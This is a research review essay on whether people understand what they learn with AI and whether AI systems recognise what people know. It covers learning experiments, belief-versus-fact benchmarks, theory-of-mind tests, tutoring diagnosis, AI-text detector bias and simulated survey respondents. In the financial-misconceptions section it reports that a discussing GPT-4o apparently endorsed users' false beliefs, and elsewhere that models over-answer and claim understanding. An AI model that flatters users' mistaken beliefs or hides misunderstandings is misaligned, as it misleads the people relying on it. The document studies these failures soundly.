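Sensible delegation could explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", although Marcoccia and colleagues rule it out because the advice was wrong. Participants could not have known that someone had chosen questions the model would get wrong. Whether it is sensible to rely on a chatbot depends on what a person could have expected, not on how the answer turned out, so someone whose chatbot is usually right about films can reasonably repeat what it tells her.

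Average confidence also rose, from 30 to 76 out of 100. But the question was "How confident are you about your answer?", and a participant who copied the turtle's colour from the model might trust the model while knowing she had forgotten the film. So the rise may reflect confidence in the model's answers more than a false belief about one's own knowledge. Asking people how many questions they could have answered alone would have distinguished between these.

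In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. If p is the chance of being right, an answer is worth on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

so it pays to answer only when p is above one half. By the averages in experiment 2, someone without AI would lose about 8 cents over the six questions, and someone with AI about 38 cents. People without AI were also answering too often, just less expensively.

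The money made some difference. In experiment 2, participants with AI asked for advice slightly less often and got 17% right instead of 10%. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question in experiment 3, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% among people with AI. The share among people without AI was still 41%.

### Practice with AI, test without it

To find out what people have learned with AI, researchers have to take it away. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, calls a person's unaided ability K₀ before a period of AI use and K₁ afterwards, and measures learning as

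ΔK = K₁ − K₀

This formula does not include the quality of the work she produces with AI. One experiment that Fan reviews had 117 participants write essays. Those with ChatGPT wrote better essays, but there was no detectable difference in how much they learned or how well they applied it to something new.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 maths students in a Turkish high school. Students who practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group, whose GPT-4 was instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice and about as well as the students without AI in the exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but students in either AI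 group would have greatly overestimated how much they had learned if they had judged it by their practice scores.

Adults learning a skill for work can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper itself reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people working without AI had run into and fixed more errors.

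Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
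| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These differences are large, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. Programmers who wanted to understand Trio may have asked more questions and would probably have learned more anyway. Participants were also paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, which encouraged them to hand over the work to the AI.

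Other experiments also show that taking AI away can leave people worse off than if they had never had it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension, some with an AI assistant that was later taken away. In the reading experiment, they had GPT-5 for the first five problems but not for the last three. Across the trials, which had 1,222 participants in total, people who had used AI did about 0.4 standard deviations worse without it and were less persistent. Losing the assistant partway through may have annoyed or discouraged them, so part of the drop could reflect less effort rather than less understanding. That explanation is less plausible for another experiment in Fan's review, in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot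 scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in traditional ways.

Figures from ordinary schooling are worse. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework in 30% less time, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Because AI use was not randomly assigned, the researchers compared how students' results changed after they adopted it with changes among students who had not yet done so. This removes any constant difference between the groups, but if students turned to AI because they were starting to fall behind, the comparison would still make AI look more harmful than it is.

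### When AI helps people learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* found the opposite effect without special tutoring software. Its 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without it. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Cheating was more common in the AI group and may explain some of the first result, but the researchers estimate that it accounts for at most about a third.

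How students used AI seems to have mattered here too. About half of the AI users mostly had it explain things, and a third mostly had it do the writing. Those who had it write produced essays that were better by about half a standard deviation on the day, but when they wrote alone a week later, they did no better than students who had never had AI. Those who asked for explanations still had higher test scores, although that estimate is imprecise. Like the programmers, the students chose how to use AI, so the comparison does not prove that asking for explanations caused the difference.

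Researchers have also found gains when they decided what the AI would do. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested 274 people on maths problems. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could be due to chance. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts. They improved by almost one standard deviation. In both studies, people still had to do the task themselves.

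The undergraduate study also combined its results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The effects varied widely, and losses often occurred where AI could do the practice for the learner.

Differences in time spent may explain much of the conflict with the Chinese results. The undergraduates spent about the same time on the task with or without AI, because they were in a laboratory with little else to do. With AI, they wrote less and read more. The Chinese students saved nearly a third of their homework time, and probably didn't spend all of it studying. AI could help people learn more per hour but still leave them knowing less if they stop sooner.

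### Do people notice what they have learned?

Loss of learning would be less of a problem if people could tell it had happened. The few studies that measured both learning and people's views of it disagree about whether people can tell.

| Study | Unaided results of AI users | How they judged their learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Worse, with the ordinary chatbot | Too optimistically |
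| Shen and Tamkin | Worse | Lower than the group without AI did |
| *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | Better | About the same as the group without AI did |
| Sungkyunkwan University | Worse for heavier users, in one group | Higher than lighter users did |

The optimism among the Turkish students extended to high achievers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Among the programmers, however, those who had worked without AI reported learning more, and they had in fact learned more. The programmers may have got the direction right because they filled in the survey after the quiz, when they had just seen what they could and could not do.

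Asia Research News' *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning* describes a study from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. The researchers divided learning into understanding a concept, solving problems and reviewing the results, and randomly assigned 88 students to use GPT-4o at different stages. Students who used it to solve problems did better on a later test than those who used it to understand the concept. Because the assignment was random, the stage at which they used it probably caused the difference.

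The other claim is that people who depend on AI learn less while feeling that they learn more. Among the students who used AI to solve problems, those who usually relied on it heavily scored lower on tests but felt they had learned more and were more satisfied. The researchers attribute the low scores to these students accepting answers uncritically. But they did not assign anyone to use AI heavily, so weaker students may just rely on it more, and people who enjoy using it may rate everything about it highly. The result also comes from few people, because the 88 students were spread over several groups.

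The undergraduates made the opposite mistake and underestimated themselves. Students with AI learned more but rated their knowledge no higher (the difference was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 10). After the second test, both groups thought they had got about 37% of the questions right, but the average score was 51%. So students who had used AI underestimated themselves somewhat more than the others did.

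Trying AI also seems to have given students a better idea of how much it helps. Those who had not used it in the experiment thought it would have raised their scores by 25 percentage points, while those who had used it estimated 4, close to the real effect of 5. Using AI does not always lead to accurate estimates, though. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced software developers finished their work believing that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

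### Talking over a mistaken belief

A misconception usually feels like understanding, so people who have one see no reason to check it. Discussing it with a chatbot might expose the mistake or make them more sure of it. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested this with common mistakes about money, such as the belief that a fund's past performance reliably predicts its future. Participants rated ten such statements from −100 to 100 and explained why they found their highest-rated one convincing. They were not told that the statements were mistaken.

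In the main comparison, the researchers assigned 785 people to one of four tasks. Some talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to correct the belief, and others talked to one instructed only to discuss it. The rest either wrote out their own reasons for the belief or, as a baseline, defined some financial terms. Everyone then rated the statement again.

Correction lowered agreement with the misconception by about 49 points more than the baseline task did. Discussion made no detectable difference to average agreement, but it raised the share of people who moved at least 5 points further towards the misconception, from 10.8% in the baseline group to 27.6%. Writing out their own reasons raised that share to about 20%.

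The discussion may have backfired because the model did not reliably recognise the mistakes. When the researchers asked GPT-4o five times about each statement, its answers varied, and on average it agreed with several of the misconceptions. It may therefore have politely endorsed some participants' false beliefs. A newer model might do better.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Only the correcting chatbot held a conversation of several turns, so the groups differed in the length of the exchange as well as its purpose. The researchers also excluded people who did not stay on topic, but only from the correction group, where 76% of participants remained, compared with at least 95% in the other groups. These exclusions could have inflated the effect, but they probably don't explain all of it. Even if everyone they dropped from that group had changed no more than the baseline, the effect would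 still be about 37 points.

A larger doubt is whether people understood their mistake. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people still held the corrected misconceptions less strongly ten days later, but on average they had moved to a neutral position, not to disagreement. Those who found the chatbot more credible also changed their minds more. Someone who drops a mistaken belief because a chatbot was convincing may not be able to say what was wrong with it. The researchers could test this by showing her an advertisement for a fund that did very well last year and asking what she would want to know before investing.

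### Checking for a false sense of understanding

Rozenblit and Keil's participants lost confidence when they tried to explain a mechanism, while the people who wrote down reasons for a financial belief often became more confident. This may be because people can see the gaps in their own step-by-step account of how a zipper works, whereas a list of reasons for a belief need not have gaps, since people can leave out whatever doesn't fit. Explaining how something works is therefore a better way to check one's understanding than arguing that one is right.

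Explaining aloud has other weaknesses as a test. People can recite what they have just read, and some, like the master craftsman, can't explain the things they are good at. Follow-up questions help to catch recitation. A memorised explanation of inflation, for example, seldom covers what would happen if everyone expected prices to fall.

Transfer problems, which differ from the examples someone has studied, test whether she can use what she has learned. They work best when a likely misunderstanding would lead to a different answer, as it would have if Maya had been asked to compare 0.125 with 0.3. People can solve a problem from memory if it is too similar to the examples, but even those who understand the topic may fail one that is too different. Giving the same problem to people who learned without AI helps to show whether it was too similar or too different.

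Unaided tests are the most direct way to find out what people still understand without AI, and a delay stops them from relying on what they have just read. The scores of the undergraduates without AI fell from 56% to 50% within a week. But researchers have to make sure that the test is unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite explicit warnings. The final study used screen recordings to check. The same problem appears outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of millions of answers on a commercial learning platform, found that results on supervised tests fell after ChatGPT's release while results on unsupervised tests rose.

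An unaided test also measures how well people work without the tool, which may matter little to someone who will always have it. A programmer who looks up the same command every week loses nothing by forgetting it. But she needs to understand enough to notice when the code is wrong, so a fairer test might be to give her AI-written code with a mistake in it.

None of these tests shows whether people *know* what they understand unless someone also asks them. A simple measure is the difference between the score a person expects and the score she gets. To find out whether AI caused a false sense of understanding, researchers need that difference for people with and without it:

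effect of AI on overconfidence = (expected − actual, with AI) − (expected − actual, without AI)

In the undergraduate study, both groups expected nearly the same score, but the AI group scored about 5 points higher. AI therefore changed overconfidence by about −5 points, making these students slightly more underconfident.

Confidence ratings also have problems. Some people who do badly on a test were unlucky, and they will look overconfident even if they judged their ability correctly. Asking about confidence can also change how people answer. In the film experiments, participants answering without AI said "I don't know" 17% of the time when they had to rate their confidence, compared with at least 32% in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing.

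All of these methods can also miss what someone loses by using an AI's answer, even if they understand it completely. Wang (2026), in *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing*, describes a writer who is struggling to qualify a claim and would have had to go back to her notes. Instead, a model gives her a sentence that works. She can explain why it is right, defend it and use it in the next paragraph, so she would pass any test on it. But in her notes she might have found that her observations fitted together differently, and ended up with a different argument. Wang offers no experiment to show how often this happens. Measuring it would require comparing the arguments of writers who received such help with those of writers who had to keep working without it, since the writer can't say what she would have found.

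## Do AI systems recognise what people know?

Suppose a woman tells a health chatbot that antibiotics will clear up her cold. To help her, the chatbot has to recognise that she believes this, even though it is false, and estimate how much she knows about bacteria and viruses. It then has to check whether she understood its explanation, and change its approach if she didn't. Researchers have mostly tested these four tasks separately, and a model can do well at one and badly at another.

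### A belief and a fact

Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford built KaBLE, a test of 13,000 questions, and gave it to 24 models. In one of its tasks, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the model chooses between yes, no and undeterminable. The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true.

Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that newer models (GPT-4o and those released after it) acknowledged false first-person beliefs 34.3% less often than true ones on average, compared with 38.6% less often for older models. When the belief was somebody else's ("Mary believes that…"), the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% if the belief was false, compared with 15.5% for the older ones.

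So the newer models can usually distinguish a false belief from the facts when the belief is someone else's, but go wrong when it is the user's. Zou gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the 10% figure is a myth. ChatGPT has presumably registered his belief in some way, since it corrects it, but it seems to be answering a different question from the one he asked.

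Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found good evidence for this. They gave ten open models KaBLE's statements in 18 different wordings. With "I believe", models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" models were 14 points less accurate on true claims. A model that checks whether the claim is true would behave this way, because it would tend to deny that the user doubts something true.

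The models' written reasoning is also consistent with this. In a sample of responses, about 43% checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for responses that didn't check. Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to fact-check, and accuracy on false claims introduced by "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" rose from 48% to 81%. Telling the models to fact-check lowered it to 37%.

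Some of that rise might come from the instruction just making models more agreeable, since "yes" is always the correct answer. Nguyen and Salim also did not test any closed frontier models. The multiple-choice format rules out what is probably the best reply to Zou, that he believes it is 10% and is mistaken.

### One idea of how minds work

Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires theory of mind. In the classic test, a character sees an object put in one place, someone moves it while the character is out of the room, and a child says where the character will look for it. Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of such problems, but Tomer Ullman had already found that trivial changes to the stories could make models fail. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, says that in earlier work models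 usually responded to what a character knew, but less than people did. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), the 41-model study found that larger models were more sensitive to what a character knew.

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's predictions about people all come from one consistent idea of how minds work. In their scenario, a man called Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open, for all 243 combinations of what he likes, what he believes is in each container and what is really there. GPT-4o's predictions best matched a set of rules that weighed Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking.

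They then changed the setting to a film festival. A film starting in five minutes replaced the box, one starting in 90 minutes replaced the basket, and action and romance replaced the fruit. If GPT-4o had been applying one general idea of how people choose, its predictions in the two settings should have matched almost perfectly, but the correlation was only 0.48. When it inferred the character's beliefs and desires from his actions, its guesses about his beliefs matched fairly well across settings (0.78), but its guesses about his desires hardly matched at all (0.18). Even within one setting, the desires and beliefs it inferred from an action often did not lead it to predict that action.

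The two settings are not quite as equivalent as the researchers intended. Waiting another 85 minutes is a much bigger nuisance than crossing a room, so a sensible person might make different predictions in each. The paper also reports no human results to show how consistent people would be. The researchers tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results don't cover reasoning models or anything released since. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to do no better.

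There is some reason to doubt that AI systems recognise what people know. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, had 28 models play a game in which characters walk in and out of a room while others move objects between containers. At the end, someone has to say what one container holds, and a correct answer earns that person's team a point. The model can give up half a point to tell a teammate the answer, which is worthwhile only if the teammate would probably get it wrong otherwise.

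Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones tracked other players' knowledge about as well as ten human players did. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect. When models answered without reasoning, extra changes in who knew what lowered their scores, but irrelevant extra events had little consistent effect, which suggests that the models were tracking players' knowledge. However, without reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at recognising that it lacked information itself. The game has only one setting, so it can't show whether the same skill would carry over to another, such as a film festival.

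### Finding a pupil's mistake

A tutor needs to know what a pupil has misunderstood as well as what she believes. *MisconceptDialogue* tested five fairly small open models on this. Each model saw a piece of maths work and had to pick the right misconception from a list of 55. The best model was right 54.5% of the time and the weakest at most 25.5%, compared with about 2% for guessing. The weakest, Mistral-7B, had been the best at judging whether an answer contained a mistake at all. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which language models did better than simple methods but worse than methods designed to represent misconceptions explicitly.

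The tutors also underrated pupils who were right. They recognised 44% of correct answers as correct when they saw only a pupil's last reply. This fell to 20% when they saw the whole conversation, because the extra context made them more likely to say that something was wrong.

Surprisingly, giving tutors a false diagnosis did not clearly make their teaching less effective. GPT-5-mini played the pupils, because misleading real ones would have been wrong. After tutoring, the simulated pupils solved a new problem 76.6% of the time if the tutor had received the correct diagnosis, 80.8% if it had received a wrong one, and 78.5% if it had received none. These differences could be chance. Without tutoring, they solved only 6.6%, so the conversations had some effect. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated pupils may have corrected their mistakes after any decent explanation.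 A real pupil might not do so as readily. Maya, for example, kept her rule about decimals after reading a good explanation.

The pass rate also depended on how the researchers judged whether a pupil had understood. Across 2,250 conversations, the pupils passed 42.1% of the time when their answers had to match the expected text exactly, and 81.3% when another language model judged them. Human markers mostly agreed with the model. On 100 clear cases, the human markers passed 88% of the pupils, the model passed 89%, and exact matching passed 52%.

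### Checking that an explanation worked

People in conversation constantly check that they understand each other, by asking what the other person meant and by asking follow-up questions that show they took in the last remark. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds of question in records of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for users. Users asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models.

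These figures compare models with their users, who have a different role. In a third set of conversations, people played the assistant, and they asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that models ask often enough, but it greatly weakens the claim that models clarify three times less often than humans. Better evidence is how often users had to correct a misunderstanding, which was in 18% of their turns with a model and 3% with a human assistant. In the ChatGPT records, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding rose from 12% at the start of a conversation to 30% straight after another such turn.

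The models did other things that could hide a misunderstanding. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants, and they readily wrote phrases like "I understand".

Shaikh and colleagues also made a test from 1,740 real opening requests, where the model had to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or simply answer. Seven models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They nearly always answered when an answer was all the user needed, but asked the right kind of question in only about 2% of the other cases. Some of those cases are debatable, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", which is labelled as needing clarification though a list of common causes seems a reasonable reply. The models are also from early 2025 or before. A small Llama model reached 54% when a second program told it which requests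 called for a question, so at least part of the problem was knowing when to ask.

None of this directly measures whether a model checks that users have understood its explanation by asking them to apply it to something new. But a model that seldom asks users what they mean probably also seldom asks what they have understood.

### Noticing and not acting

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take speech as input, using requests that are harmless in themselves but call for a different answer depending on who is speaking. In one, a child asks how to use a power drill to make holes in a wall. A good answer would take the child's age into account, for instance by suggesting that she find an adult. The researchers told the models beforehand that the right answer might depend on the speaker's voice. They separately asked the models whether the speaker was a child or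 an adult.

| Model | Identified the child's voice when asked | Took it into account when answering | Took it into account when told in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0% | 0.5% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-Omni, with reasoning | 92.0% | 18.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5% | 0.0% | Not reported |

Qwen3-Omni could get the speaker's age from the recording when asked directly, but the question itself directed it to her voice, so the model may not have worked out her age while it was explaining the drill. Similarly, a shop assistant might be able to say what colour a customer's coat was if asked, without having thought about it at the time.

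Gemini's results are more informative, because it did much better when it was told in words that the speaker was a child. It could recognise a child's voice and could adapt its answers for a child, but it often failed to adapt them when the voice was the only clue. With angry speakers, Gemini adapted its answer only 32% of the time even when told that the speaker was agitated, so the problem seems mostly to be that it didn't recognise the need to calm the person down first. Most of the speech was synthetic, but repeating some of the tests with human recordings gave similar results.

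*VoxSafeBench* is about safety rather than teaching, but a tutor could fail in the same way by recognising that a pupil doesn't understand and then moving on to the next topic. A test that only checks whether the tutor recognises the pupil's confusion would miss this failure.

### Writing mistaken for a machine's

Software can also fail to recognise what people know by wrongly labelling their work as AI-generated. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays as AI-generated. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, and all seven flagged 18 of them. The detectors were far more accurate on essays by American eighth-graders.

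The researchers' explanation was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. If every token had a 1 in 10 chance, the perplexity would be 10, and at 1 in 50 it would be 50. Many detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI, but people writing in a second language also tend to choose common words, which lowers perplexity. When the team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the students' essays, false alarms fell to about 12%.

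Detectors have done better in newer tests. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), Yang Jiang and colleagues reported that detectors trained on essays from the GRE, an exam for graduate school, were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector hardly ever flagged human writing of reasonable length as AI-generated, while an open-source one often did. However, Jabarian and Imas used texts such as reviews and news articles rather than essays by language learners, and the GRE detectors had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of essay they were tested on. The 61% figure is therefore a poor guide to the best current detectors, but a school can't assume that it bought one of those.

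The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because most essays may be honest. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays and a detector flags 90 of those 100. If it also flags 61% of the 900 honest essays, it wrongly flags 549 students, or 86% of everyone it flags. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag nine students.

### Surveys without people

Some researchers save time and money by having a language model fill in a questionnaire as if it were a particular kind of person. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested this method in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They gave profiles of 263 Lithuanian employees to 37 models, then compared the models' answers to 68 questions about change at work, engagement and performance with the employees' own answers.

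The best model scored 0.81 on the researchers' overall measure of similarity. A statistical method that uses no language model, and only reproduces the patterns in other employees' answers, scored 0.82. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The statistical method only works if some human answers are already available, but showing the models some real people's answers did not close the gap.

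The models' answers were too tidy. A real employee's answers to different questions had a standard deviation of 1.19 points on average, while a simulated employee's had one of 0.79. This can mislead anyone who relies on the relationships between answers. The researchers trained a program on the simulated answers, used it to predict something about real people, and measured its success with

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² ÷ Σ(actual − average)²

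R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. Training on human answers gave an R² of 0.28, while training on simulated answers gave −0.14, which is worse than guessing the average. The simulated data also showed four indirect effects (one attitude influencing another through a third) that were not detectable in the human data.

The models did get the general direction of most relationships right. Changing the job role in a person's profile changed the answers by about as much as real managers' answers differ from those of other staff, and changing the gender made almost no difference. So a model might help a researcher try out a questionnaire before spending money on a real survey. But these results come from only one survey, from the first weeks of the pandemic in 2020, and three-quarters of the respondents were women.

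### Injustice or inaccuracy?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that people can be wronged as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little weight because of prejudice. Fricker's example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where the jury won't believe Tom Robinson because he is Black. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks a concept for it. Women who were sexually harassed before there was a term for it had this difficulty.

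Jackie Kay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shakir Mohamed extended these ideas in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024). They argue that AI can amplify existing prejudice about whom to believe, give some groups worse access to knowledge than others, and misrepresent experiences for which it lacks adequate concepts, which they call hermeneutical ignorance. They also argue that people can deliberately use AI to discredit others. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), Au and Noronha describe hermeneutical ignorance as built into current systems, which cannot detect when their own output causes this kind of harm.

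Fricker did not count every undeserved loss of credibility as an injustice, because a listener can make an innocent mistake about how much someone knows. Most of the failures in tutoring and conversation look like innocent mistakes. A tutor that misidentifies a pupil's misconception, or marks her right answer wrong, has misjudged her, but nothing in the *MisconceptDialogue* results suggests that this happens because of who she is. A model may also tell a user she doesn't believe what she has just said she believes. This is irritating, because she is the authority on her own beliefs, but the model would do the same to anyone.

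The charge fits best when a model judges the same words differently depending on who says them. Wang and colleagues played models two job candidates reading the same script, one in a male voice and one in a female voice. Asked who was more suitable as chief architect, Qwen3-Omni chose the man regardless of who spoke first. Part of the bias in these tests came from forcing a choice, but adding a neutral option only raised the rate at which models avoided an unjustified preference from 2.8% to 14.3%. Even if a model doesn't hold prejudices as Tom Robinson's jury did, the woman may still have been wronged. The responsibility would then lie with the people who built the system or chose to use it for hiring.

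Detectors are a harder case. The ones Liang and colleagues tested responded to predictable wording rather than nationality, and their makers may not have foreseen the effect, so it could count as an innocent mistake, at least until 2023. It is much less innocent for a school that knows about the problem to trust the software over a student who says she wrote the essay herself.

When researchers simulate survey respondents, they don't disbelieve anyone, because they don't ask any real people. Fricker recognised a form of testimonial injustice in which prejudice keeps people from being asked. A company that simulates its staff to save money is probably just getting bad data. The charge of testimonial injustice is more plausible if researchers mainly simulate the hardest-to-reach groups, since those people may already have had little chance to speak for themselves. Earlier work cited by Lukauskas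 and Šarkauskaitė also found that models portray such identities unreliably.

Finding unjust errors also requires comparing error rates between groups. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of native speakers' essays and 10% of everyone else's, at a school where 5% of students are not native speakers. Its overall false-alarm rate is 1.45%, which sounds tolerable. The school would have to calculate the rate for each group to discover that non-native speakers are ten times as likely as native speakers to be falsely accused.

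## What harm does each error do, and how should decisions allow for it?

People who credit a model with too much understanding may act on its wrong answers. They can also lose something when its answers are right, if they stop working out why. People who credit it with too little miss out on its help, or are unprepared for what it can do. Which error is worse depends on the decision being made.

### Illusions of understanding in science

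Messeri and Crockett (2024) warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". They found that researchers hoped AI would digest the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse huge datasets and judge papers. Because people tend to trust a source that seems objective, Messeri and Crockett expected scientists to treat such tools as colleagues and to fall for three illusions. The examples here are invented.

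| Illusion | Mistaken belief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory depth | I understand this better than I do | A program predicts which patients will return to hospital, and a doctor thinks she knows why they return |
| Exploratory breadth | We are considering every hypothesis we could test | A team studies loneliness only through online posts, because AI can analyse text cheaply |
| Objectivity | AI has no point of view, or represents everyone's | A psychologist assumes that simulated participants cover all kinds of people |

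The first illusion has the best support. Rozenblit and Keil found it when they studied how well people think they understand things like zippers, and Messeri and Crockett accept that it predates AI. They cite a study in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon felt they understood it better themselves.

The other two are forecasts. The best precedent for the second comes from social science, where online studies made questionnaires more common than observations of behaviour. This shows that a cheap method can change what researchers study, but not that they failed to notice the change. There is some later evidence of narrowing. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, conclude that feedback between people and AI systems is already making ideas more alike. They also think AI could greatly improve how people reason, though not by default.

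### Can reliable answers weaken understanding?

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that AI answers can weaken people's grasp of reasons even when the answers are reliable. People can be justified in believing something either because it comes from a reliable source, such as a textbook, or because they understand the reasons for it themselves. Nobody has time to work out the reasons for most of what they believe, so people have to understand the reasons in their own field and take the rest on trust. This trust is reasonable as long as somebody has checked the reasons.

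According to Hila, a language model passes on what people have worked out but has no access to the reasons. If its answers are reliable, an engineer has less need to know why a formula holds, and a student has less reason to learn it. Even if every answer is correct, when enough people stop working things out, fewer will be able to spot an error or revise a standard when conditions change, and later models will have less good material to learn from.

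Hila accepts that people have always relied on experts and instruments they don't understand, but argues that somebody can still give the reasons. Commuters cross a bridge without checking the engineers' work, and the engineers rely on equations that others worked out. The dispute is therefore about whether AI will leave nobody who can give the reasons. When a crack appears in a bridge, it matters a great deal if nobody in the engineering firm can explain why the bridge stands up, though it does no harm if a driver can't.

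Good evidence that a treatment works may be enough to justify using it, even if no one understands how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They were right to use it because they had good evidence that it worked, although they could not explain why it also irritated the stomach.

Hila offers no experiment, but the experiments on learning suggest that people often learn less when AI does their practice for them and can learn more when they ask it for explanations. Hila also accepts that people would have new reasons to work things out themselves if reliable knowledge began to run short. The erosion therefore seems possible but not inevitable, and most likely where nobody rewards people for understanding.

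### What too little credit costs

Underrating a model can mean refusing useful help, as many parents did after seeing the chatbot Dewey make strange mistakes. A fair test can also go out of date quickly. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes trying GPT-5.5 on a mathematical problem he had left open in 2016. The model made little progress, but about a month later OpenAI sent him a proof. His test may well have been accurate about GPT-5.5, but anyone who applied the result to AI in general would soon have been wrong.

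People can also miss dangerous abilities. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, reports that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet released, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard, but did not break the full version. Anyone who assumed that a language model could only repeat known attacks would have had no reason to prepare for new ones.

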